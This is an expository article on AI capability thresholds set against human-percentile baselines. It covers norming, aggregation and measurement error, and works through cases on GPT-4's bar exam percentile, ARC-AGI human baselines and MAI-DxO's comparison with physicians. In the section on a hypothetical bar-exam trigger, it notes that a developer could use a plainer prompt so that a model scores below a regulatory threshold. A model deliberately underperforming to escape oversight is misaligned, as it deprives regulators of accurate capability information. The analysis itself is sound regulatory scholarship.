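# Defining AI capability thresholds against the distribution of human ability

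## What a human-percentile threshold is

A human-percentile threshold is a point at which a rule about artificial intelligence (AI) takes effect because a system's measured ability has reached a stated percentile, meaning that it outscores that percentage of a stated group of people. For example, a rule might take effect when an AI system outscores 90 percent of adults on a reasoning test. Human-percentile thresholds are one kind of capability threshold, which is any level of measured ability that triggers a legal duty, restriction or safety measure. The duty might be to notify a regulator, guard the model more closely or stop developing it.

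Bills, company safety policies and research proposals often use looser phrases such as "human level" or "expert level", which omit the percentage and usually don't specify which people the AI is being compared with. Such a phrase can trigger a rule only if a developer and a regulator, working separately, would translate it into roughly the same number. Most of the difficulty lies in measurement, and examiners and psychologists encountered much of it long before anyone proposed regulating AI.

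### Why tie a rule to people

AI researchers already routinely compare their systems with people. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), which criticizes this practice, notes that benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) in areas ranging from language understanding to Go often use human performance as the main yardstick.

Human-percentile thresholds appeal to rule-makers partly because the unit is familiar. Few legislators know what 71 percent on a benchmark amounts to, but "better than nine in ten pharmacists" means something to them. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, which sets out nine scales for comparing AI with human abilities, makes this case and also argues that such scales last longer than benchmarks. Once systems approach full marks, a benchmark stops being informative and researchers replace it with a harder one. Human abilities stay relatively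 fixed, so a scale based on them should remain useful until AI passes the whole human range. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a sample of people on the tasks given to the AI system, is not much use after the benchmark changes. Somebody therefore has to connect each new test to the scale.

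Comparing a system with people also helps in assessing its consequences. An employer can replace a worker with a machine once it does the worker's tasks well enough, so comparing the machine with people who now hold the job comes close to measuring what matters for a labour rule. For misuse, the concern is whether a system gives attackers something they lack. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to testing for dangerous capabilities, uses the discovery of software vulnerabilities as its example. A threshold there could be a test score, the number of flaws found from a known list, "high-school level" performance, or a level beyond what attackers can already manage. Setting either of the last two requires some knowledge of what people can do.

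### Four choices behind every such threshold

In practice, setting a human-percentile threshold takes four choices: a reference population, a test with its testing conditions, an aggregation rule and a cut-off. The word "human" alone is not enough to compute a percentile. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), a mathematical treatment of artificial general intelligence, notes that people differ in culture, education and access to tools, and that there is no canonical mix of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources. It concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That may well be right, but a legal rule does not have to be derived from theory, because legislators can stipulate the missing details. The paper's formalism shows what they would have to specify: the tasks, how often each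 comes up, how to score them, and how much time, computation and outside help the system gets. A human-percentile threshold also needs a group of people to compare the system with.

The reference population is the group of people against whom a score is compared, such as all adults, bar exam candidates or virologists. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) separates norms, which represent such a population, from "user norms", which describe whoever took the test, including volunteers. Human baselines in AI research tend to be user norms. Romero and colleagues complain that researchers rely on people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers. Even a careful framework can mix populations. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The population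 also needs a date, because human ability can change. WestEd's *Notes from the Field*, on American school testing, describes how pupils may have dropped in percentile rank between 2019 and 2021 when schools judged them by pre-pandemic norms. At least for what people learn in school, human ability is less fixed than the durability argument assumes.

Norming turns a raw score into a position within a reference population. Testers give the test to a sample of that population and record how the scores are distributed. This works only if everyone takes the same test, and the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003), a digest of the American professional code for testing, says that comparable scores also depend on uniform directions, conditions and scoring. People and AI systems are seldom tested so uniformly. One side may have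 a time limit while the other has a search engine or a hundred attempts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, therefore asks developers to publish the human results with their statistical uncertainty and to disclose any differences between the human test and the AI test. The choice of tasks matters just as much. Majumdar proves that if a system's performance collapses on some neighbouring group of tasks, an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can overturn the conclusion that the system is general.

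An aggregation rule combines scores from several domains into one verdict. Suppose two tests each have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and a system scores 145 on one and 100 on the other. These scores put it at about the 99.9th percentile in one domain and the 50th in the other. The average of the two percentiles is 75, but the average of the two scores is 122.5, which is at about the 93rd percentile on either test. If the threshold is the 90th percentile, the system passes when the regulator averages scores, but fails when the regulator averages percentiles or requires the 90th percentile in every domain. *Norms and Standardized Scores*, a set of course slides on testing, warns against averaging percentile ranks because equal steps in rank are not equal steps in score. Five extra points take a test-taker from the 50th percentile to the 63rd, but from the 98th only to the 99th.

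*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* sets three conditions for the cut-off: an expert can tell what the level means, there is a reason to think that reaching it makes the threat more likely, and experts looking at the results would agree on whether the system has passed it. It also says the cut-off should be agreed before testing starts. The second condition is hard for a percentile to meet, because reaching the 90th percentile of human ability doesn't in itself make a harm more likely.

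### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced thresholds

A norm-referenced threshold specifies a position among people, such as "the 90th percentile of adults". A criterion-referenced threshold specifies what the system can do, such as "finds eight of these ten software flaws without help", regardless of how many people can do it. The distinction goes back to a 1963 article by the psychologist Robert Glaser. James Popham, a specialist in educational measurement, illustrates it in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014) with a pupil who spells 90 percent of the words on a test correctly. The same score could put the pupil at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the comparison group spells.

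Glaser had tested bomber crews in the Second World War, where ranking made sense because the air force had a limited number of places to fill. He later worked on teaching methods that brought nearly every student close to full marks, which made ranking them meaningless. Popham insists that the terms "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe interpretations of a score, not tests. A regulator could therefore set a threshold based on what an AI system does and separately report how many people could do the same.

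For rules that protect the public, the testing profession tends to favor the criterion. The California State Personnel Board summary bases the pass mark for licensing exams on the knowledge and skill needed for acceptable work in the occupation, and says examiners should not adjust it to control how many candidates pass. A safety rule for AI is similar, because a dangerous level of skill at designing pathogens is dangerous whether one person in ten or one in ten thousand has it. A rule about job losses is different because it is partly about how AI ranks against workers.

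Other triggers don't use human ability as a reference. A training-compute trigger counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, as the European Union's AI Act does for one of its presumptions. A model-comparison trigger depends on whether a new system beats existing ones. Romero and colleagues consider that reference point very volatile at the present pace of progress. An estimated-risk trigger takes effect when the estimated likelihood and severity of harm together pass a limit.

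### A worked example, with measurement error

If a test's scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in the general population, a score of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean, at about the 98th percentile. The calculation is to subtract the mean from the score, divide by the standard deviation, and look up the result in a table of the normal curve. Among specialists, whose scores are also normally distributed but with a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 10, the same 130 is half a standard deviation above the mean, at about the 69th percentile.

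| Score | Percentile in the general population | Percentile among specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 114.2 | 83 | 14 |
| 119.2 | 90 | 28 |
| 124.2 | 95 | 47 |
| 130.0 | 98 | 69 |
| 137.8 | 99.4 | 90 |

A threshold set at the "90th percentile" without specifying the population could therefore be a score of 119 or 138. A system that scored 130 would pass the first threshold but fall 8 points short of the second.

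A person's score on a test varies from one sitting to the next, and so does an AI system's. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of the scores that one test-taker would get from repeated sittings under identical conditions. Suppose it is 5 points. The general population's 90th percentile is a score of about 119, and scores 5 points below and above that are at about the 83rd and 95th percentiles. A system whose true score is at the 83rd percentile would reach the 90th-percentile threshold on roughly one run in six. If its true score is exactly at the threshold, each run has an even chance of falling below it, and a developer who runs the test five times has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one score below the threshold. The rule therefore has to specify the number of runs and which of them count.

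The norms also contain error. If the specialist figures came from only 25 people, the standard error of their mean would be 2 points, and an error of that size would put a score of 130 at either the 62nd or the 76th percentile, depending on its direction. Ties add a smaller ambiguity, because NCME counts the people below a score, while the Michigan Assessment Consortium counts those at or below it. In a table of 52 test-takers in *Norms and Standardized Scores*, a raw score of 30 is at the 54th percentile by the first convention and the 67th by the second.

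American courts have already dealt with a legal threshold on a human-normed scale. The Constitution bars the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, and Florida refused to count anyone with an IQ above 70 as disabled. An IQ of 70 is at about the 2nd percentile on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) because it ignored the standard error of measurement. When a score's margin of error includes the cut-off, a state must also consider evidence of how the person copes with daily life. AI thresholds would benefit from a similar band around the cut-off, within which the score alone would not determine whether a system had met the threshold.

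The Court has had less success with combining test scores. Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had five IQ scores: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Their average is 74.6. The trial court noted that the lowest, 72, could mean a true IQ of 69 after allowing for error. In 2025 the justices agreed to decide how courts should weigh several scores together, but in 2026 they dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith*, without deciding. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, observed that none of the parties had offered a single scientific method for weighing the scores. Justice Alito, dissenting, called reliance on the lower bound of the lowest score "flagrantly unsound". Smith's scores all measured one ability in one man, on a kind of test that psychologists have normed for generations, whereas a threshold for general-purpose AI would have to combine different abilities.

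### Whether "human level" is the right reference point

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject the comparison with humans altogether. They argue that people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists, because evolution fitted them for a narrow set of tasks that mattered to survival and they cannot see their own blind spots. People find walking easy and chess hard, but the reverse turned out to be true for machines. Although Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better, so he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore consider human level an arbitrary point on the scale of possible ability and would rather measure how fast a system learns new tasks.

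Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

A rule-maker doesn't have to settle that dispute, which is about the word "general". Carlsen is still the right comparison for judging whether a machine could outplay professionals, and human ability is still the relevant level for a security system built to stop human intruders, however arbitrary that level may be. The argument is a stronger objection to thresholds that require human-level ability at everything. Chess programs won by searching enormous numbers of moves, without matching a grandmaster's judgement. A system could likewise become dangerous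 through a few very strong abilities while it was still worse than most people at other things, and a rule that applied only once it had caught up in those too would take effect too late.

Romero and colleagues still compare AI with people, but instead of a single point of comparison they propose a separate scale for each capability. Each level on a scale stands for the proportion of people who succeed at tasks of that difficulty. One can then ask what level of logical reasoning 30 percent of people reach, and whether a given system reaches it. This method does not require human intelligence to be general.

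The approach requires that tasks most people fail also tend to be harder for AI. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could call this wishful thinking, but they cite experiments with simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, in which success followed a smooth curve as measured difficulty increased. These results are encouraging, though the tasks are much simpler than planning a cyberattack. Another limitation is that once a system outscores everyone, its percentile stays the same however large its lead. A rule meant to distinguish small leads from large ones therefore needs a criterion that does not depend on human performance.

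## One GPT-4 bar exam score and its several percentiles

In March 2023 OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that most American states require to practise law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400, "around the top 10% of test takers". Others soon repeated the percentile without some of its qualifications. Guinness World Records' *Highest AI score in the US Bar Exam* puts GPT-4 ahead of 90 percent of all the humans who have taken the test.

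By the end of May, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued that the 90th percentile was too high. The final version of his paper, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), puts the same score at about the 68th percentile, the 62nd or below the 50th, depending on which candidates GPT-4 is compared with. He also doubts part of the score itself, but this has a smaller effect on the percentile.

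### How the exam is scored

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share, takes 12 hours over two days. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes its structure. Half of the 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The other half come from six essays, worth 120 points in total, and two longer exercises, worth 80 in total, in which candidates use supplied materials to draft something like a legal memo. (Both kinds of written work count as "essays" below.) States generally set no minimum for each part, so a strong multiple-choice result can make up for weak essays. The pass mark ranges from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona, and is most often 270.

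The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, releases average scores and pass rates but no percentiles for the total score. Anyone who wants to convert GPT-4's score of 298 to a percentile therefore has to infer the distribution from other data.

OpenAI's report cites score distributions for the other exams that GPT-4 took, but Martínez checked the references and found nothing about the bar exam. Katz and three colleagues, from Stanford's CodeX centre and the legal AI company Casetext, had run the exam for OpenAI. Their draft paper was mainly about the score and mentioned the percentile only in a footnote, which referred to a chart from a recent sitting. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the percentile was based on the Illinois exam of February 2019.

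### Four comparison groups

Illinois published percentile charts for its own bar exam until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. The two exams were similar in content and scoring but not identical, so the charts give only approximate percentiles for Uniform Bar Exam scores. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, which is close to OpenAI's figure.

But many people who fail in July try again in February. The Bar Examiner, the NCBE's magazine, estimated that about 68 percent of February 2019 candidates nationally were repeat takers. ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026) puts the figure at 71 percent for February 2026. Repeat takers do much worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35 percent of them passed, compared with 62 percent of first-time candidates. Martínez estimates from the Illinois charts that the median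 score was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so the typical February candidate scored below the most common pass mark.

Martínez therefore turned to the Illinois chart for July 2018, the latest July chart available. On that chart, GPT-4 falls at about the 68th percentile overall and the 48th on essays. Even in July, about 23 percent of candidates nationally are repeat takers, who average 16 points less than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. A person who fails and retakes the exam also counts more than once.

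Comparing GPT-4 only with first-time candidates was harder, because nobody publishes their score distribution. Martínez assumed that it follows the normal curve and estimated the mean and standard deviation. The NCBE gives first-timers' mean multiple-choice score as 143.8. It also scales essay marks so that the two halves have roughly the same mean and spread, so he doubled this figure to get a mean total of 287.6. For the spread of the total, he used New York's pass mark and its pass rate among first-timers. If a known share of candidates score below a known mark, the standard deviation is

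σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean and z is the point on the standard normal curve below which that share of candidates falls. (For each half separately, he used the spread of all July candidates' multiple-choice scores.) His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points for the total. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or 0.3 standard deviations, which is at about the 62nd percentile. Its essay score of 140 is slightly below the mean, at the 42nd.

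Combining a national mean with one state's pass rate is questionable, but it makes little difference here because GPT-4's score is so close to the mean. Any standard deviation from 30 to 40 points would put the score between the 60th and 64th percentiles.

Finally, Martínez compared GPT-4 only with people who had passed, since a claim about outperforming lawyers should not count candidates who did not become lawyers. He removed every score below 270 from his curve. Of every 100 first-timers, about 31 score below 270 and 62 score below GPT-4, so GPT-4 outscores 31 of the remaining 69, or 45 percent. His results table gives the 45th percentile, although his abstract gives about the 48th. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of models trained on bar exam questions, uses the 45th. For the essays, Martínez removed scores below 135, as if everyone who fell short on one half had failed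 the whole exam. He calls this assumption implausible but expects the errors to cancel across the two halves. This method puts GPT-4's essays at about the 15th percentile.

| Comparison group | Basis of the estimate | Overall | Multiple choice | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | Illinois chart, 2019 | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | Illinois chart, 2018 | 68 | 86 | 48 |
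| First-time candidates | Normal curve from NCBE and New York data | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | The same curve above the pass mark | 45 (abstract: 48) | 69 | 15 |

Even "first-time candidate" has two meanings. The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics Snapshot* (2026) gives one set of figures that counts only attempts in the reporting state, and another that counts any earlier attempt at the multiple-choice section anywhere. Someone who failed in New York and then took the exam in Illinois would be a first-time candidate in the first set and a repeat candidate in the second.

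All four groups are also self-selected. Candidates have typically spent seven years in higher education, and most have paid for a preparation course, so percentiles among them are weak evidence of where GPT-4 stands among adults in general. People who have just passed are not a good sample of practising lawyers either, because they took the exam at the peak of their preparation. Many lawyers with twenty years in practice would probably do worse without revising. Martínez adds that candidates gain little by scoring far above the pass mark, so a high percentile means less on the bar exam than on a law school admission test, where higher scores help applicants get into selective schools.

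### Doubts about the essay grades

All these percentiles take the score of 298 as given. Martínez checked the multiple-choice half by running it 50 times, with two prompts and five settings for the randomness of the model's answers. GPT-4 averaged 75.6 percent correct, almost exactly the 75.7 percent that Katz and colleagues had found. (Their own total is 297, because they convert this result to 157 points where OpenAI's total implies 158.)

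Two of the four researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, jointly graded GPT-4's essays by comparing them with "representative good answers" that state bars publish. They settled on an average of 4.2 out of 6 for both kinds of written work. The resulting 140 points are the same proportion of 200, but in the real exam a candidate's essay points also depend on scaling, and therefore on how well other candidates wrote.

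Martínez objects that this grading differed from the official procedure in three ways. Official graders have detailed guidance on what each answer should contain, but Katz and colleagues reported no such rubric. They also reported no training in bar exam grading. Official graders first mark the same 30 essays blind to make sure they apply the same standard, while the researchers knew at first that they were grading a machine. The sample answers were a poor substitute for a rubric. Maryland's examiners describe theirs as neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones, so it is unclear what grade an equally good answer should get.

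GPT-4 also received the essay questions differently from human candidates, who get all the parts of a question together. Katz and colleagues gave it one part at a time, lightly reworded, because they had found that this produced more detailed answers.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process, but say that they debated every essay grade and tried to be conservative, and that other lawyers who reviewed samples gave the same or higher grades. They also published GPT-4's answers so that readers could judge for themselves. They argue that any error is too small to change the conclusion that GPT-4 passed. That seems right, because its total of 298 is 28 points above the most common pass mark.

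The percentile is more sensitive to how the essays were graded. Martínez calculates that if they deserved 9 points fewer, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-timers on the essay half. Its total would then be 289, which is at about the 52nd percentile on his curve, down from the 62nd. I see some reason to suspect generous grading, because OpenAI's own table puts GPT-4 at only the 54th percentile on the writing section of a graduate admission test and between the 8th and 22nd on a school exam in English literature. But those exams test other kinds of writing, so the evidence is only suggestive.

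Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative. They said they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used pre-pandemic results because law students' learning seemed to have suffered during Covid-19. Neither reason addresses the objection about repeat takers. The essay scores affect how many points GPT-4 should get, and the July 2018 chart also predates the pandemic but gives the 68th percentile. Both sides agree that the lack of published score distributions complicates any conversion.

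GPT-4's percentile depends more on the disputed choice of population than on the disputed score. Taking 9 points off its essay score lowers its percentile among first-time takers by about 10 points, while changing the comparison group from February candidates to those who passed lowers it by about 45.

### A hypothetical trigger at the 75th percentile

Suppose a law required developers to notify a regulator once a system reached the 75th percentile on the bar exam. GPT-4, at about the 90th percentile of February candidates, would meet the threshold. The same answers would fall short when compared with those of July candidates, first-timers or those who passed. If the law said only "test takers", the regulator could pick the February chart and the developer could pick the July one, since both charts describe real test takers.

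Whether GPT-4 reaches the threshold also depends on how the law combines the multiple-choice and essay scores. If the law counted only multiple choice, GPT-4 would reach the threshold in every group except those who passed. If it required the 75th percentile on each half, GPT-4 would miss the threshold even among February candidates, because its essays scored at the 69th percentile.

A developer could also influence the result through the prompt. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice section with a bare instruction to answer the question, and it got 70.9 percent right, for a scaled score of about 150, which is at the 64th percentile of first-timers. With worked examples and a more careful prompt, it got 79.5 percent right, for a scaled score of about 164, which is at the 87th percentile. Even if the law specified the population, a developer could stay below a threshold on this section by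 using the plainer prompt.

A rule-maker could avoid converting scores to percentiles by writing a score into the law. On Martínez's curve, the 75th percentile is a score of about 311 for first-timers and about 321 for those who passed. The law could also use the pass mark, which states already use for licensing. Finding that GPT-4 passed in every state using the exam required no score distribution, so the argument over repeat takers does not affect that result. Whether a legal duty should begin at the pass mark would depend on what the law was meant to prevent. A separate question is whether an exam written for people measures the same ability in a model.

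The choice of group determines how early the duty begins, because a threshold is supposed to take effect when the first system reaches it. As models improve, they reach the 75th percentile of February candidates first and that of the people who passed last. The duty would have applied to GPT-4 at its release if the threshold were set against February candidates, but only to a later model if it were set against any of the other groups. Developers have released much stronger models since 2023, and the choice of group doesn't matter for a model that scores high enough. A score of 340, for instance, would be at about the 93rd percentile of first-timers and the 90th of those who passed, both well above the 75th.

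## Disputed human baselines in puzzles, medical diagnosis and software work

Thousands of people sit the bar exam every year, and OpenAI and Martínez disagreed about which of them to count. Most AI benchmarks have no such population, so researchers who want a human baseline have to recruit people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and found a human baseline in only 49. Of those 49, 28 omitted the number of people tested, only one stated a time limit for answering, and only one gave the screen resolution.

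Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly documented study may still have been done carefully. To measure how much the missing details matter, they tested 153 people on a set of 960 questions from ten of the benchmarks, under four conditions. The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds, long enough to catch the gist of a scene but too short to look around it, or until the participant moved on. Participants read the question before seeing the image in half the trials and only afterwards in the other half. The main experiment reduced every question to two possible answers, so guessing would get 50 percent.

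People averaged 66.9 percent when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds without knowing the question, and 81.0 percent when they knew the question and had unlimited time. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 outscored people in the first condition, but only 6 outscored people in the second. A regulator would be unlikely to choose an 80-millisecond glimpse as the human standard, so the 14-point range overstates the uncertainty about an ordinary baseline. But a careful researcher might well show the question either before or after the image, and with unlimited viewing time that choice alone changed human accuracy by 5.2 points. The answer format had a larger effect, as restoring the benchmarks' original options (up to five per question) lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points on a subset of questions.

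One published baseline was far out of reach. For V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95 percent, while the participants in this experiment managed 60.6 percent at best. They could not zoom in, and Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were simply too small to see on their screens. (The comparison is approximate, because the published figure covers the whole benchmark in its original format.)

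Where no human baseline exists, writers sometimes assume one. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) compare AI with people on several benchmarks. For two of these, one of office tasks and one of household chores for robots, they set the human score at 100 percent because the designers had picked tasks that people routinely do. They label this as an assumption, and it is a natural one, but the fact that people can do a task doesn't mean that everyone who tries it will succeed.

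### ARC-AGI puzzles: the average person and the pooled panel

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded. The puzzles test how well a system works out unfamiliar rules. In ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

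The Foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people and describes the benchmark as 100 percent solvable by humans. Yet Margondai and colleagues report that only 62 percent of the 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded. These figures can both be right because the first pools everyone's successes and the second averages over attempts. If ten people each try the same ten puzzles and each fail four, with the failures spread evenly, six people solve every puzzle. The group can therefore solve all ten puzzles, although each person solves only six.

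A system that scores 70 percent is above or below human level depending on which of these statistics is used. The Foundation's competition set a different threshold, offering its grand prize for a score of 85 percent. The reported time that people need also depends on the statistic. Margondai and colleagues give a median of 2.2 minutes per attempt, while the Foundation says that a task takes people about five minutes on average. A minority of very slow attempts would pull the mean above the median.

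ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 board of coloured cells and has a handful of possible moves, but gets no instructions and must discover the goal. The Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Staff prompted them to stop after 20 minutes on one game, and they had to stop after 30.

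A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of the ten people completed every level, though on many games six or more did. Of 414 candidate games, the Foundation included 135 in its three sets for demonstration, testing and competition. The claim that people can solve all the games therefore follows from how the Foundation chose them. It could be true even if individuals had a low success rate. If each person has a 30 percent chance of finishing a game, independently of the others, there is an 85 percent chance that at least two out of ten will finish it.

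The Foundation also excluded sessions from participants who quickly skipped hard games and moved on to easier ones, on the grounds that they seemed to have misunderstood the incentive. But participants earned $5 per solved game, whatever its difficulty, so skipping the hard ones was a reasonable way to earn more. The Foundation also didn't count a try as an attempt unless the player made more than 30 moves, so people who gave up at once do not appear as failures. Both rules make sense for finding out whether a game is playable, but they inflate estimates of the share of people who can play it.

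### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't compare success rates directly. For each level that a system completes, the Foundation compares its number of actions with a human baseline and squares the ratio:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system took. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. A system that fails to complete a level gets zero for it, and one that beats the baseline gets at most 115 percent. Later levels count more, so in a five-level game the last level counts five times as much as the first. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

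The baseline h comes from what the Foundation calls the "upper-median" player. The scorers take everyone who completed the level, rank them from fewest actions to most, and pick the middle person. When the number is even they pick the slower of the two in the middle, so that with four finishers the third sets the standard. That sounds like a typical human, but the ranking leaves out everybody who failed. If those people count as having done worse, the baseline's position among the ten players depends on how many of them finished:

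| Players who complete the level, out of 10 | Finisher who sets the baseline | Players who do worse | Percentile in the panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2nd | 8 | 80 |
| 4 | 3rd | 7 | 70 |
| 6 | 4th | 6 | 60 |
| 10 | 6th | 4 | 40 |

"Human level" is thus a stricter standard on hard levels than on easy ones. The average member of the panel could also score well below 100 percent. Suppose four people finish a level in 20, 25, 40 and 60 actions and six fail. The baseline is 40, the finishers score 115, 115, 100 and 44 percent, and the average over all ten, counting failures as zero, is 37 percent. A rule that took effect when a system "matched the human score on ARC-AGI-3" would have to specify either 100 percent, the Foundation's definition of beating the benchmark, or the score of an average player.

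Squaring the ratio makes low scores hard to interpret. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a study of how models perceive the games, points out that squaring penalizes exploration heavily, because every exploratory move counts as an action. The Foundation replies that under a plain ratio, a system taking twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%, which would blur the difference between nearly human and clearly worse play. Exploration also adds to the human players' action counts, since their baseline comes from their first encounter with the game.

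When the benchmark came out, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score of any major model, at 0.50 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.40, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 had 0.20 and xAI's Grok 4.20 had 0.10. If all the games had five levels, a model could score 0.5 percent by solving only the first level of every game, with 3.7 times as many actions as people. It could also get that score by matching people on the first level of about four of the 55 test games and failing every other level.

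To save money, the Foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, which is true relative to 100 percent but not relative to a score as low as GPT 5.4's. Without the cut-off, a model that finished the first level of every five-level game just after that point would have earned about 0.27 percent, which is more than GPT 5.4's whole score. Scores this low show that a model is far below the baseline, but they are not a reliable way to rank models.

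### Tools and eyesight in ARC-AGI-3

A larger disagreement is over what the models may use. On the official leaderboard, they get a short prompt telling them to win but no harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one that researchers at Duke University had built. That harness let the model run code to search and transform the record of its earlier moves. On another game, the model scored zero with or without the harness.

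The Foundation argues that a harness tuned to known games contains human intelligence, and that a generally intelligent system should manage without one, just as the Foundation's human players had no preparation. It also argues that success with a harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games, and cites these two results. But the researchers had built their harnesses around three other games, so both of these were unfamiliar, and success on one of them depended on the harness. A rule about risk would have to give harnesses more weight, because people who misuse a model can build software around it, and its score without any is a poor guide to what they could make it do.

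It is also unclear whether people and models face the same task, since a person sees a picture while a model receives the board as a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* contends that perception, more than planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation intended the opposite, and cites the Duke result as evidence that perception and format don't hold models back, since the same model could win from the same numbers. But code that transforms the record of the game may handle some of the perception, which weakens that evidence. If the paper is right, part of the gap between models and people comes from how the test presents the board, and a low score is weak evidence of poor reasoning.

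Other differences favour AI. Only actions count against the score, so a model may think for as long as it likes before each one, whereas the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Academic researchers also mostly have to work with the 25 public games. *Schema* (2026), which studies an agent that learns a game by writing a program to describe it, uses those games because the Foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use. The Foundation considers the public games too easy and too exposed to count as evidence of progress, and never officially lists scores on them. Two accurate reports of "performance relative to humans on ARC-AGI-3" may therefore be based on different games.

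### Medical diagnosis without search, and with it

In 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was four times as accurate as experienced doctors. The system has a language model play a panel of five physicians, one of whom keeps a list of likely diseases while another argues against the leading diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

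Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or the AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model that holds the case file supplies the answers. If the file doesn't mention a test, this model invents a plausible result, so that a missing answer can't serve as a clue. Another model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. Diagnoses graded four or five count as correct, because they would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis.

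The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They tried only the 56 most recent cases and got 19.9 percent right, with the best of them reaching 41 percent. MAI-DxO got between 80 and 85.5 percent right on all 304, depending on how much it could spend on tests. (The difference in cases didn't favour the AI, which tended to do better on the recent ones.)

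Nori and colleagues barred the physicians from using search engines, medical websites or AI, a reasonable precaution because the published cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But doctors don't work under those restrictions, and critics objected. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* listed the resources the doctors lacked, including textbooks and colleagues, and asked whether the test rewarded spotting "zebras", medical slang for rare diseases, over recognizing common ones. Margondai and colleagues add that the cases were selected for being extreme and that Microsoft was evaluating its own product.

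Nori and colleagues concede much of this. None of their patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. They also say that a generalist would refer many such patients to a specialist, and ask whether AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. A smaller problem is that the doctors had reason to hurry. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

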